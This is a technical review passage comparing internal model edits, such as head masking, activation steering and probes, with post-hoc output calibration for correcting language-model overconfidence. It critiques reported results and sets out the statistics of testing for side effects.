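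Ren and colleagues list the full size of each dataset but not the number of test questions. The reported accuracies suggest three runs of 500 questions each. For example, Mistral-7B's reported accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, is 0.8773 ± 0.0046. Runs with 440, 440 and 436 right answers out of 500 would give exactly these figures, and most of the other accuracies in the main results are also consistent with three runs of 500.

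With so few questions, ECE can't distinguish well between two methods that are both fairly well calibrated. If confidences were spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 on 500 questions from chance alone. Both methods in the table have an ECE close to that.

The results across models and datasets are more consistent. CoCHI has a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all three models on MMLU, SciQ and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), and for Llama and Gemma on two further datasets. A lower ECE in all 13 comparisons would be unlikely if the mask had no effect. But the difference is larger than both spreads in only three, so the typical gain is small.

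The gain on MMLU also depends on the confidence threshold that separates the classes. Ren and colleagues tried five alternatives to 0.5, between 0.2 and 0.9. ECE ranged from 0.056 to 0.071 and was worse than temperature scaling's 0.057 for four of the five. The Brier score was better than temperature scaling's at every threshold.

The mask seems to reduce underconfidence more than it reduces the overconfidence it targets. Among right answers with low confidence, it reduced ECE on MMLU by 0.10. When every answer in a group is right, ECE equals 1 minus mean confidence, so mean confidence rose by about 10 percentage points. The improvement was smaller among confident errors. Both changes may partly reflect how the groups were formed. If answers were grouped by the unedited model's confidence, the groups contain answers with unusually low or high confidence, and almost any disturbance would tend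 to move both groups toward the middle.

### What the ablations test

Ren and colleagues compared CoCHI with five other masks on MMLU to show that the choice of heads matters. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give an accuracy of 0.25.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating for confident errors | 0.204 | 0.475 |
| Not facilitating for confident right answers | 0.239 | 0.152 |
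| "Interfering" for confident right answers | 0.427 | 0.069 |
| Both of the first two sets, without ranking | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| Random heads, "size-matched" | 0.211 | 0.433 |
| CoCHI's top-ranked heads | 0.612 | 0.049 |

Removing the attention heads behind a model's confident errors makes it perform worse than guessing. These heads evidently help produce right answers too, which makes sense if right and wrong answers rely on the same basic abilities.

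The paper doesn't state how many heads each mask removes, but Nam and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Across their Llama 3 models, between 26% and 53% of heads were facilitating, depending on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first mask would remove about 260 to 540 heads and the second about 490 to 760. CoCHI removes ten, so the table mostly compares removing a few heads with removing hundreds.

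The random mask probably has hundreds of heads as well, because its accuracy was close to 0.21 in every run, and removing ten random heads out of 1,024 would be unlikely to do that much damage each time. If so, the control doesn't show that CoCHI's ten heads are better than any other ten. To show that, researchers would need to test many random masks of ten heads, preferably from the same layers. The same test would show whether random masks also raise low confidence and lower high confidence.

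The gates don't seem to generalise well. The second mask leaves only the heads that were facilitating for confident right answers, which should be enough to produce such answers, but accuracy on new questions was no better than guessing. CoCHI fits 1,024 gates to at most ten questions from a class, and MMLU covers 57 subjects, so the gates may fit little beyond those few questions.

The label "interfering" in the third row is misleading. Nam and colleagues use it only for heads with two low gates, but Ren and colleagues use it for heads with one high and one low gate. Going by Ren and colleagues' description of their two fits, Nam and colleagues would call these heads irrelevant. Removing them still lowered accuracy by 17 points, which is further evidence that the roles found on a few questions don't hold for others.

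### Steering heads instead of switching them off

Ren and colleagues also tested Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier method that adds steering vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. It was designed to make answers more truthful, not to calibrate confidence. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with the intervention, using the temperature-scaled model as the unedited baseline.

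| Model | MMLU | MedMCQA | OpenBookQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1 → 58.5 | 57.5 → 37.5 | 68.3 → 52.0 | 87.9 → 86.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.9 → 39.8 | 48.7 → 32.9 | 51.0 → 35.7 | 86.7 → 57.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 → 66.9 | 56.1 → 56.7 | 60.8 → 61.0 | 91.7 → 92.5 |

Llama's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam also fell, from 73.6% to 53.9%. Calibration worsened too. Mistral's ECE on MMLU was 0.369, compared with 0.090 under temperature scaling. But Gemma's accuracy rose slightly on every dataset.

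Steering strength may explain the difference between the models. Ren and colleagues describe the baseline as using a fixed strength, and earlier experiments found that Gemma-2-9B needs a much wider range of strengths than other models. A strength that has a small effect on Gemma could be too large for Llama and Mistral. The accuracies for Llama and Mistral also varied by as much as 16 points between runs, which suggests an unstable set-up. The results suggest that steering heads without tuning the strength for each model is risky, but they are a poor guide to how well the method could work.

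Steering can also improve both accuracy and calibration if the edit uses information about which answers are correct. CORAL, from Miao and colleagues, trains a probe to estimate which answers are right, then shifts the residual stream along the direction the probe learns. It improved accuracy and calibration in all three models they tested, and the baselines included Inference-Time Intervention. Training the probe on three to five layers together brought no meaningful gain over using one. Unlike CoCHI, CORAL is meant to change answers, by making the right option more likely.

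### Making the edit permanent

CoCHI's mask is the easiest of these edits to make permanent, because a developer can delete the selected heads. Fitting the mask took between 39 and 88 seconds on average, depending on the model.

Deleting the heads would also affect everything else the model writes. Ren and colleagues chose the heads using prompts that ask for a single letter, and tested them only on such prompts. A head that contributes little to choosing between A, B, C and D may still matter when the model has to explain its answer, and they didn't measure that effect.

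## What happens to answer accuracy and other behaviour?

An edit that improves calibration may also change what a model answers, how often it declines to answer and how well it writes. The reach of these side effects depends mainly on when the edit is active. An edit can change an answer only if it is active while the model is producing that answer. A permanent change to the weights affects every task the model performs.

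### Edits made after the answer

Zhao et al. and Li et al. both edit the model only at the confidence step. Li et al. chose this timing because changing activations during the reasoning could push the model into states where it reasons unreliably. A developer using Li et al.'s method can also supply the text between the answer and the confidence value, rather than letting the model generate it, so the edit can't alter that text either.

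This protection depends on the model giving its solution before its confidence rating. When Miao and Ungar used a prompt that asks for the rating first, steering the rating reduced accuracy.

An edit can affect the conversation after the answer, for example through the text the edited model has written. If the model has written that its confidence is 40, that statement is in the context when the user asks a follow-up question, and the model may then withdraw a right answer or recheck a wrong one.

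An edit can also affect later tokens through the key-value (KV) cache. As a transformer generates text, it stores vectors called keys and values for every position in every layer, so that later tokens can attend to that position without recomputing them. An edit at one layer changes the keys and values that later layers compute at the same position, and these stay in the cache after the edit ends. In Qwen2.5-3B, editing the MLP block in layer 30 changes the cached vectors in layers 31 to 35. Editing the MLP block in layer 35, the last layer, changes none because no attention block comes after it.

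The experiments of Li and colleagues show that edited vectors in the cache can affect what the model computes at later tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the edit at the fifth of the six tokens worked although the model computes the report at the sixth, so the effect must have passed through attention to the cached vectors. Without a mask, edits at the first two tokens did almost nothing, so the influence may fade within a few tokens, but none of these studies reports what happens in the next turn. A developer can prevent the edited vectors from affecting later turns by discarding those cache entries and running the finished text through the unedited model once, although the altered confidence statement would remain in the text.

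### Edits active during the answer

The results for Ji and colleagues' method, which steers the model while it writes, differ widely between datasets, which the averages given earlier don't show. The table shows four cases, with correct answers and refusals as percentages of all questions. The last column is the fall in correct answers divided by the rise in refusals, on the assumption that every lost correct answer became a refusal, which is how the researchers explain the losses.

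| Model and dataset | Correct answers | Refusals | Share of new refusals that replaced a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 26.4 → 23.9 | 15.4 → 43.6 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 23.5 → 21.0 | 42.8 → 55.8 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 71.3 → 70.6 | 5.4 → 8.2 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, NQOpen | 60.8 → 59.5 | 3.5 → 6.5 | 43% |

A loss of 2.5 points on PopQA is about a tenth of the questions that Mistral or the smaller Llama model had answered correctly. The last column also suggests that as a model gets better at the task, abstaining loses more correct answers for each wrong one it removes. For Mistral on PopQA, the edit removed 25.7 points of wrong answers and 2.5 points of correct ones. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on NQOpen, it removed 1.7 points of wrong answers and 1.3 of correct ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good,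 the edit barely helps in the second case. These shares are rough, because most of them rest on differences of only a few points.

The edit can also make the model hedge more on answers it still gets right. In the version of the method that uses less compute, where probes predict the uncertainties, the average verbal uncertainty of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers on PopQA rose from 0.17 to 0.39. With the full method, it rose only to 0.20. Some added doubt is appropriate because, as Ji and colleagues point out, a model can be right by luck. But a user who sees hedges on many right answers may learn to ignore the hedges.

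### Effects on fluency, relevance and general ability

Testing an edit on short factual questions reveals little about how it affects longer replies. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a test suite called SteerScope to measure a much wider range of side effects. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, for making Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters express a chosen concept. Eleven scores measure side effects on fluency, relevance to the user's instruction, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, and the handling of harmful and harmless requests, among other things.

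The table shows results for the smaller model. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was and how fluent it was. The first figure in each cell is for English prompts, and the second is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
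| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |
| A-PSR, a learned steering method | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08, 1.12 | 0.30, 0.47 | 0.03, 0.06 |

The difference-in-means vector is the method most similar to the vectors used to steer confidence. In English, it reduced fluency almost as much as it increased concept expression. In the other languages, concept expression increased by the same amount, but fluency and the third score fell more than twice as much as in English. The researchers had chosen each method's strength to give the best combination of the three scores on English prompts, so these losses don't come from carelessly chosen strengths.

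The overall side effect is the average of all eleven losses, each divided by the range of its scale. For A-PSR, this average was 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.12 in the larger one, equivalent to losing 11 or 12 percentage points on every measure. The average can hide a severe loss on one measure if the other losses are small. In both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did also had a larger average loss.

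SteerScope's concepts have little to do with confidence, and a reply that has to bring in an unrelated subject will be less relevant. That can't explain the whole loss of relevance, since prompting the model to do the same task caused a much smaller loss. Still, the results are better evidence about edits applied throughout a reply than about an edit at a single readout position.

Earlier evidence looks more favourable to steering but includes little data on side effects. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that edit a model's internal representations. These edits controlled the target behaviour better than prompting in 18 comparisons and worse in 7. Only seven comparisons measured how well models kept their general abilities, and editing did better than prompting in four.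 Most of the comparisons came from papers about editing methods, which may bias the results, according to the survey.

### Raising doubt can lower thoroughness

Steering one behaviour often changes many others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they could steer, they applied its steering vector at five strengths to 96 prompts and generated four replies each time. A judge model rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a line to measure how each rating changed with steering strength.

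Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The researchers limited the strengths to a range in which the text didn't degenerate, so a check for garbled or repetitive text would have missed these changes. The exact sizes depend on the judge, whose scores agreed closely with one human rater's on only four of the fifteen behaviours checked.

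Steering Gemma-3-4B toward disclosing uncertainty had the side effect of making its replies less thorough, although steering it toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty. An edit like that of Ji and colleagues could therefore make long answers less thorough as well as more cautious, and a test on one-sentence answers wouldn't show the loss of thoroughness.

The angle between two steering vectors poorly predicts the side effects of steering. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't predict when steering A raises B but steering B lowers A, which happened in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. Measures of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The finding that the directions for confidence and accuracy are nearly at right angles therefore doesn't guarantee that steering confidence during a solution will leave accuracy unchanged.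 Under Miao and Ungar's joint prompt, accuracy did change.

Safety can suffer in the same way. According to the survey by Wehner and colleagues, steering a model toward happiness made it refuse fewer harmful requests, while steering it away from harmfulness made it less helpful. Making a model more aware of gender could increase its bias about age. Ong and colleagues found that a vector nearly at right angles to the refusal direction could still change how often the model refused. A developer who edits confidence should therefore measure how often the model declines because it doesn't know the answer separately from how often it declines because the request is harmful.

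### Effects that differ between inputs

Wehner and colleagues report that even steering vectors that work well on average can have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, especially where the model already shows the desired behaviour. A vector that lowers mean confidence might therefore raise it on some questions, perhaps those where the model was already cautious, and ECE could still improve overall.

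Side effects in a particular setting are also hard to measure reliably. Ong and colleagues grouped their prompts into six settings, such as coding tasks, emotional conversations and borderline harmful requests. When they split the prompts for Gemma-3-4B in half, the side effects in each setting correlated at 0.66 between the halves. After they subtracted each side effect's average over all six settings, the correlation fell to 0.28. Most of what they could measure reliably was this average, so a small test in one setting is weak evidence about another.

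Wehner and colleagues found little evidence about long replies or multi-turn conversations, and early results suggest that vectors built from short answers don't steer long ones well.

### Permanent edits

A permanent edit has these risks on every input. Accuracy collapsed when Ren and colleagues used larger head masks, but they describe CoCHI's small mask as improving calibration "while preserving accuracy". However, if the reported spread in Llama's MMLU accuracy is correct and there were three runs, the results don't rule out a true loss of five points.

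Removing attention layers can also harm calibration without a matching change in accuracy. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed whole attention layers from Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of layers removed, and calibration error sometimes fluctuated much more than accuracy did. The paper suggests that some heads matter little for accuracy but a lot for confidence. Removing a whole layer is far cruder than removing ten selected heads, so CoCHI's effect should be smaller. Still, a developer who deletes heads to fix calibration on one task should check it on other tasks, even where accuracy does not fall.

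### What the confidence studies measured

The table shows which side effects the main studies of confidence editing tested. "Deserved confidence" means confidence in right answers.

| Study | When the edit acts | Answer accuracy | Damage to deserved confidence | Unrelated tasks | Text quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | after the answer | unchanged by design | not measured separately | not tested | not tested |
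| Li and colleagues | after the answer | unchanged by design | measured | not tested | not tested |
| Miao and Ungar | in a separate run | unchanged by design | not measured separately | not tested | not tested |
| Ji and colleagues | during the answer | measured | measured from wording | not in the main results | not in the main results |
| Ren and colleagues | on every input | measured | partly, as calibration error by group | not tested | not tested |

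The gaps matter most in the last two rows, because the edit by Ji and colleagues changes whole replies and CoCHI deletes heads, which can affect everything the model writes. An edit that changes only a number or a "yes" can damage little text, and a developer can switch it off for other tasks.

### How large must a test be?

Suppose a model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error of that accuracy is

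√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. If a researcher tested the edited model on a different 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be larger by a factor of √2, about 3.1 points. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, the researcher would detect a true loss of two points only about 16% of the time.

Using the same questions before and after helps, because most answers don't change and so add no noise to the comparison. Let b be the number of answers that go from right to wrong, and c the number that go from wrong to right, out of n questions. Then

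loss = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose an edit is tested on 500 questions. If 14 answers become wrong and 4 become right, accuracy falls by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.84. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the loss is probably real. If another edit makes 60 answers wrong and 50 right, accuracy again falls by 2.0 points, but the standard error is 2.1 and the test is inconclusive. The second edit has also changed the correctness of 22% of the answers, which readers can't tell from the accuracy before and after the edit. Papers should therefore report both the number of answers that become wrong and the number that become right.

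If the model samples its answers at random, some will change between runs even without an edit. Running the unedited model twice shows how many changes to expect from sampling alone.

Finding no significant loss of accuracy doesn't show that an edit is safe, because the test may have been too small to detect one. It is better to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and accept the edit only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss is below that limit. Suppose the limit is one percentage point, and the edit changes the correctness of 4% of answers, equally in both directions. For an 80% chance of passing, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit, the researcher needs about 2,500 questions, each answered by both the original and the edited model. If each model answered a separate set of questions, each set would need about 30,000. With 500 paired questions, the acceptable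 loss would have to be at least about 2.2 points to give the same chance of passing.

The same procedure can test whether the edit preserves deserved confidence. The researcher takes the correct answers that had high confidence before the edit, measures the share that lose it, and compares the upper limit of that share with a maximum chosen beforehand.

### Which other tasks to include

Tests of an edit that runs while the model is answering should include long replies, other languages, harmless requests the model should fulfil and harmful ones it should refuse. A permanent edit also needs tests of general abilities, such as mathematics and coding, with calibration measured on each.

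Ong and colleagues offer a way to choose further behaviours to check without steering the model first. Their forecast of how steering behaviour i will affect behaviour j is

predicted effect = (Wvᵢ)ᵀrⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector and rⱼ is a probe for the other behaviour a few layers later. The matrix W, fitted on ordinary text, estimates how an activation changes between the two layers. For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It is less useful for predicting size, which depends mostly on how sensitive the affected behaviour is to steering in general.

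If the edit is applied after the model has answered, its effect on the next turn needs testing. A researcher could ask the same follow-up question, such as whether the model would revise its answer, in three versions of the conversation. The first contains the original confidence statement. The second contains the statement produced under the edit, with the cache rebuilt by the unedited model. The third contains that same statement but keeps the edited cache. Differences between the first two versions come from the changed text, and differences between the last two come from the activations stored in the cache.

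## Does editing the inside work better than correcting the output?

A developer can also correct overconfidence by replacing the model's confidence value with a more accurate one, leaving the network unchanged. This method, called post-hoc calibration, is older and much simpler than internal editing. An internal edit is worth the extra work only if it achieves something that correcting the output can't.

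### Four ways to remap a confidence value

All four standard methods learn from labelled answers, meaning answers whose confidence and correctness the developer knows. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both use the log-odds of the confidence c:

z = ln(c / (1 − c))

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number T:

c′ = σ(z / T)

With T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). For a multiple-choice question, the developer divides every option's logit by T. As *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) notes, this changes the probabilities but not the predicted option.

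Platt scaling adds a shift. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives it as

c′ = σ(az + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = −2.48, a confidence of 90% becomes 20%, and 99% becomes 45%.

Histogram binning, as *Local Calibration* (2021) describes it, sorts labelled answers into bins by confidence and replaces each answer's confidence with the accuracy of its bin. If a model was right on 50 of the 200 answers in its top bin, a new answer in that bin gets a confidence of 25%.

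According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), isotonic regression also learns the bin edges from the data, and the corrected confidence can never fall as the original rises. Suppose four equal-sized groups, in order of rising confidence, are right 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% of the time. The second group is right more often than the third, so the method merges them and gives both a corrected confidence of 25%.

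Temperature scaling fits one number and Platt scaling fits two, so neither needs many labelled answers. Histogram binning needs enough labelled answers in every bin, and isotonic regression can overfit a small sample because it may create many steps.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of answers by confidence, and neither does Platt scaling if its slope a is positive, so AUROC stays the same. *DirEAG* (2026) relies on this property. It collects a confidence value under each of five prompts, from cautious to highly confident, and corrects each value with a separate b for each prompt but a shared positive slope. This can remove each prompt's bias without changing the order of answers rated under the same prompt.

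### Output correction compared with circuit editing

Zhao and colleagues compared all four methods with their circuit edits in four settings. The table shows ECE, and its last row gives the better of their two edits for each setting, which was mean ablation on PopQA and steering elsewhere.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
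| No correction | 0.568 | 0.507 | 0.176 | 0.555 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.245 | 0.021 | 0.304 |
| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Histogram binning | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.232 | 0.033 |
| Better internal edit | 0.018 | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.103 |

Platt scaling beat the better internal edit in all four settings. The difference was small for Llama on PopQA but large for Qwen on NQOpen.

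Temperature scaling did badly on PopQA and NQOpen, probably because it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it. Raising T only brings a 90% confidence closer to 50%. With confidences near 50%, a model that is right 20% of the time would still have an ECE of about 0.30, which is close to what the researchers measured for Llama on PopQA and Qwen on NQOpen.

The results for histogram binning are harder to explain. It raised ECE on MMLU from 0.176 to 0.232, even though it had about 7,000 labelled answers for estimating the bins' accuracies. If the split was random, sampling error can't explain an increase that large, so the implementation may be faulty. Histogram binning and isotonic regression could therefore do better than the table shows.

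The data splits also gave the internal edits a slight advantage. Zhao and colleagues fitted each calibrator on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, but they reported results for the edits on the full dataset, which they had also used to choose the steering strength. The calibrators had thousands of labels, but the edits also needed labels to find the wrong answers, supply the correct ones and choose the strength.

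A more serious limitation is that the comparison uses only ECE. If Llama's original confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, Platt scaling would make it nearly constant, giving an excellent ECE but little information about which answers are right. Brier scores for the corrected values would show whether steering keeps more of that information than Platt scaling does.

Zhao and colleagues respond that they intend circuit editing as a mechanistic complement to existing calibration methods, not as a way to outperform them. They argue that reducing ECE by editing only the components they found is further causal evidence for the circuit.

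### Why not report the probe's number?

Corrections that keep answers in the same order of confidence, such as temperature or Platt scaling of the original "yes" probability, can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the original confidence did. Li and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's AUROC, which measures this separation, from 66.5% to 90.3%, a gain those corrections could not produce. They compare their approach with temperature scaling in their argument, but they didn't test any output calibrator.

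Since the probe that controls the edit may supply all of the extra information, a developer could simply report one minus its estimated probability of error. The developer could also keep whatever the model's own report adds, by giving Platt scaling a second input:

c′ = σ(a₁z + a₂w + b)

Here z is the log-odds the model assigns to "yes", and w is the log-odds the probe estimates for the answer being right. This correction can change how the answers rank by confidence, and so can raise AUROC, without changing the model's computation.

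The argument is even stronger for Miao and Ungar's two-stage method, because the probe in the first stage already produces the number that the second stage steers the model to state. Reporting that number directly would take almost no computation and avoid steering error. They report results for token probability, stated confidence with and without steering, and SteerConf, but not for the probe's own estimate.

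The steered values keep some of the original variation between questions, so steering could still do better if the model's stated confidence contained information that the probe misses. Comparing the Brier scores of the steered values and the probe's estimates would show whether that variation is useful or noise.

### CORAL corrects probabilities, not activations

Miao and colleagues call CORAL a steering method, but it works by reading activations and then adjusting the output. It applies to multiple-choice questions and runs the model once for each option, with that option written after the question. It averages the activations at one layer over the option's tokens and passes the result to a probe, a small neural network. The probe predicts how far the model's probability p for that option is from the ideal value:

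r = 1 − p if the option is right, and r = −p if it is wrong

The method subtracts the average prediction over the options, so that the corrections sum to zero, and adds the results to the original probabilities:

p′ⱼ = max(pⱼ + γr̃ⱼ, 0) / Σ max(pₖ + γr̃ₖ, 0)

Here r̃ⱼ is the centred prediction for option j, and γ sets the strength, which worked best at 1. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and the centred predictions are −0.30, 0.26, 0.02 and 0.02. With γ = 1, the new probabilities are 0.40, 0.46, 0.09 and 0.05, so the answer changes from the first option to the second. The researchers also describe γ as the size of a shift in activations, but their equations leave the activations unchanged.

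On MMLU, CORAL raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2% and cut its ECE from 18.5% to 3.3%. The researchers also trained a probe on 10,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and the RACE reading-comprehension exams, then used it on four other benchmarks without retraining. Each table cell gives accuracy, then ECE, in percent.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
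| ARC-Challenge | 61.9 → 73.5; 8.6 → 3.7 | 64.3 → 74.4; 4.8 → 4.1 | 54.2 → 63.8; 6.2 → 5.5 |
| HellaSwag | 81.2 → 82.4; 32.9 → 3.1 | 77.6 → 81.4; 28.5 → 10.4 | 76.4 → 82.0; 29.5 → 11.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4 → 63.2; 11.4 → 10.7 | 49.8 → 65.4; 17.6 → 7.2 | 48.0 → 62.8; 17.1 → 11.5 |
| Math-MC | 44.9 → 45.7; 20.2 → 3.2 | 56.8 → 58.0; 5.1 → 3.2 | 40.0 → 43.7; 13.1 → 6.5 |

The paper summarises these results as average improvements of 14% in accuracy and 49% in ECE. Both figures are relative; in absolute terms, the accuracy gain is about 7.6 percentage points.

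The accuracy gains are more impressive than the ECE gains because temperature scaling can't improve accuracy. The ECE gains are harder to judge because the baselines don't include temperature scaling. Ren and colleagues found that temperature scaling alone gave Llama-3.1-8B an ECE of 5.7% on MMLU. The three models tested with CORAL had ECEs between 3.3% and 6.2% on the same benchmark.

Miao and colleagues also tested whether a few internal features control calibration. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations, selected 300 features by how often they were active and how well they correlated with r, and removed them one at a time, which changed ECE by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Groups of features did no better. Steering with the 128 features that had the largest effects lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised ECE by 0.14.

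These results suggest that information about correctness is spread over many features, at least when confidence is measured from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. They don't rule out a compact mechanism for stated confidence, which the model may compute differently.

### A classifier in place of an edit

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, use a classifier's output directly as the confidence score. They average the activations over the tokens of the model's answer, then train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from this average and the answer's token probability whether the answer is right. Because the classifier's inputs include activations from the answer itself, it can in principle distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which Miao and Ungar's probe can't do.

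The researchers also introduce a score for how useful a confidence value is in making decisions. A user trusts an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold u, which is high when errors are costly. The score at that threshold is

EURO(u) = [(1 − u)·A + u·B] / [(1 − u)·R + u·W]

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers, A is the number of right answers the user trusts, and B is the number of wrong answers the user rejects. AUC-EURO is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If a model is right half the time and its confidence is always 50%, its ECE is zero but its AUC-EURO is only 0.75. A perfect estimator scores 1.

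The table shows averages over six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each cell gives smoothed ECE, then AUC-EURO. Kernel smoothing, another output calibrator, replaces bins with a smooth curve.

| Source of confidence | MMLU | Tool calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.17; 0.72 | 0.22; 0.53 | 0.15; 0.66 |
| Histogram binning | 0.11; 0.77 | 0.02; 0.78 | 0.08; 0.77 |
| Kernel smoothing | 0.07; 0.79 | 0.02; 0.78 | 0.08; 0.77 |
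| Classifier, late layers | 0.07; 0.83 | 0.07; 0.87 | 0.08; 0.77 |

On tool calls, where the model must write a correct request to another program, the output calibrators had a lower calibration error, but the classifier was much more useful for decisions. The calibrators moved most confidences close to the base rate, while the classifier's estimates covered the whole scale. On summaries, the classifier was no better than the calibrators.

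The researchers also tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression with Qwen3-30B-A3B. On tool calls, isotonic regression had a calibration error of 0.021 and an AUC-EURO of 0.795. A classifier that used compressed activations from every layer scored 0.027 and 0.868. Adding post-hoc calibration to the classifiers generally reduced their calibration error further without making them less useful.

### Does steering still help after calibration?

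To test whether an edit does more than a calibrator, a researcher can apply the same calibrator to the edited and unedited models and compare the results. If the edit only shifted the scale of the confidences, the calibrator will correct both models equally well.

Nikas and colleagues ran this test with their ambiguity vectors on seven models, using four calibrators: temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration (a more flexible relative of Platt scaling). When confidence was measured from token probabilities, steering still improved AUC-EURO after calibration in only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Even in that model, the best steering strength was 200%, meaning the added vector was twice as long as a typical activation. The ambiguity vectors also didn't consistently outperform 20 random directions.

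Fine-tuning did much better than steering. DART, the researchers' fine-tuning method, trains the model on questions with known answers and penalises changes in activations outside the space spanned by the ambiguity vectors. On AmbigQA, Llama-3.3-70B had a smoothed calibration error of 0.458 with steering, 0.127 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.090 with DART. But usefulness, measured by AUC-EURO, was almost the same with DART (0.778), ordinary fine-tuning (0.777) and a version of DART that used random directions (0.774). Nearly all of the gain in usefulness on this dataset therefore came from fine-tuning rather than from the ambiguity vectors.

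Vectors built from confidence or correctness might pass the same test, but Zhao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Miao and Ungar don't report results from that test for their edits.

### What could an internal edit add?

Editing a model's internal components can change how it words its reply. If a model writes "The answer is certainly Bournemouth", showing a corrected figure of 30% next to the sentence gives the user two conflicting signals. Adding suitable doubt to free text is harder than replacing a number or a "yes" in a fixed field, and the method of Ji and colleagues does it while the model writes. A simpler alternative would be to give the model the probe's estimate and ask it to reword its reply to match. Steering would be worth using only if it were more reliable than that or needed less computation.

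An edit might also change what the model does next. For example, Kumaran's steering changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. This could help an agent that has to decide whether to look something up, although software around the model could make the same decision from a probe's estimate.

Interventions can also provide causal evidence about overconfidence, which neither a calibrator nor a probe can. That evidence can help researchers understand overconfidence and may eventually help developers train models that have less of it, even if correcting the output gives users better confidence estimates today.

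### Access, labels and tuning

Platt scaling needs only confidence values and labelled answers, so a developer can use it with a closed model. A probe needs access to the model's activations, and an edit also needs software that can change them during generation. Companies have this access to their own models, but their customers usually don't.

All of these methods need labels, but in very different amounts. Subramani and colleagues trained classifiers on 25 examples of tool calls by Gemma 3 12B, and most of them outperformed histogram binning and kernel smoothing trained on 1,000 examples. Li and colleagues trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Miao and Ungar needed the model to attempt each problem 50 times to measure how often it succeeded.

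Edits also need the most tuning, and the right settings depend on both the model and the wording of the confidence prompt. Zhao and colleagues repeated their search for Qwen on PopQA with three other wordings, and the new top-ten lists shared eight, seven and six components with the original. The average effect of swapping the answer also varied about threefold between wordings, so a steering strength chosen for one prompt could be far too strong or too weak for another. Platt scaling may also need refitting for a new prompt, but it has only two parameters.

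### Does it matter which components are edited?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether locating a fact in a model helps to change it. They used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, stored each of 652 facts. They then replaced each fact with a false one by editing the MLP weights of a single layer, repeating this at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13).

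The main editing method succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, so success varied too little for tracing to explain much. But the conclusion also held for other editing methods and measures of success. Even in a version of the task designed to resemble causal tracing, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

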